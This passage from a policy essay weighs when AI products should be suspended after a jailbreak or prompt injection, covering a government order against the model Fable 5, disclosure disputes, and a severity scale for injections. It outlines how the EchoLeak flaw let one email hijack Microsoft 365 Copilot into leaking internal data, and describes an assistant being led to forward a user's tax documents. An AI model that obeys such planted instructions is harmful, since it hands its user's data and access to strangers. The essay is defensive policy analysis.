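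On these assumptions, officials could have been right to want a pause on 12 June but wrong to keep the controls until 30 June. The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well, but it shows why a suspension needs a review date, since the evidence about a jailbreak changes much faster than an export-control order does.

Companies can also withdraw part of a product. Suppose blocking every request to Fable 5 related to cybersecurity would have removed the danger, while users lost only a tenth as much as they would from a full withdrawal. By the same arithmetic, the block would be worthwhile at any *q* above 0.2%. At 1%, the company should restore the model but keep the restriction. Anthropic eventually imposed a milder restriction with its new classifier. It couldn't do so on the night because the order was based on users' nationality, even though a jailbreak is no less dangerous when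 an American uses it.

This assumes the company can still switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as with Kimi K2.7, anyone can keep a copy and no one can recall it. Such a developer has to do this reasoning before release.

A company could commit in advance to criteria for withdrawal, as it can for release. The criteria would need to specify what evidence triggers a suspension, which smaller restrictions the company will try first, how long it has to investigate, and what it must show to bring the product back. The requirements for bringing the product back were missing in June. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the government's concern, so the company couldn't have learned from it what to repair.

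It is less clear who should apply the criteria. Researchers who report jailbreaks know the problems with leaving it to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Officials said similar things about Anthropic.

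But a government also creates problems when it acts secretly and overnight. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, whom Nolan quotes, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. If reporting a narrow flaw can get a product withdrawn, a company has a reason not to look for flaws or record them.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. After the suspension, it also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. By August the White House had a framework under which it asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. More testing before release should reduce surprises afterwards, but companies still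 can't look up what kind of jailbreak would lead to another order.

### Withdrawal after a prompt injection

The severity scale is for jailbreaks in which a user wants help with a cyberattack. With a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't want knowledge or skill from the model. He wants the access that its user has given it. Two of the four scores carry over almost unchanged, and the others need a new meaning:

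| Score | For a jailbreak | For a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What the attacker can do that other tools wouldn't let him do | What the hijacked agent can read, send, change or spend |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | How many users it works on, and how many kinds of harm it can cause |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort an attack takes | The same |
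| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | The same |

The decision to withdraw a product should not rest on a moving baseline, which compares it with rival products. If a stranger's email can make an assistant forward its user's tax documents, she is harmed even if a rival's assistant would have done the same, and the attacker couldn't have got her documents by hijacking someone else's assistant. In *Explained*, Kumari summarises more suitable advice from Microsoft, which is to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique.

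EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would rate high on the first three of the revised scores, because one email was enough to steal a company's internal data and many companies were potentially exposed. It would score zero on discoverability, because specialists took months to find it and kept it confidential. That zero would lower the total, so the flaw would look less urgent while it stayed secret during the five-month repair. A provider shouldn't assume that nobody else will find a flaw this easy to use.

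A provider usually doesn't have to withdraw a whole product when an injection attack is found. The attack needs a route from the attacker's text to some harmful action, and the provider can often close that route for every customer with one change to its own software. For example, Copilot could have stopped reading email from outside the company and continued to summarise internal files. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is different because it concerns what the model knows and can do, which is hard to separate from what makes it useful to programmers.

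The provider can also warn users that an attack is in circulation, so that they can disconnect their mailboxes or decide that they need the assistant enough to accept the risk. But criminals can also learn from the warning that a weakness exists, so the provider should block the route the attack uses before explaining why.

If the maker of the email assistant learns on a Friday evening that a stranger's message can make it forward documents, it can stop the assistant from sending anything to new recipients that night. Users would still get their summaries and drafts, but would have to press "send" themselves for a few days. This inconvenience is so small that one credible report should be enough to justify it, even before anyone has confirmed how often the attack works. If the maker can't disable sending on its own, it should switch off the whole assistant, because any mailbox leaked while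 it stays on can't be made private again.
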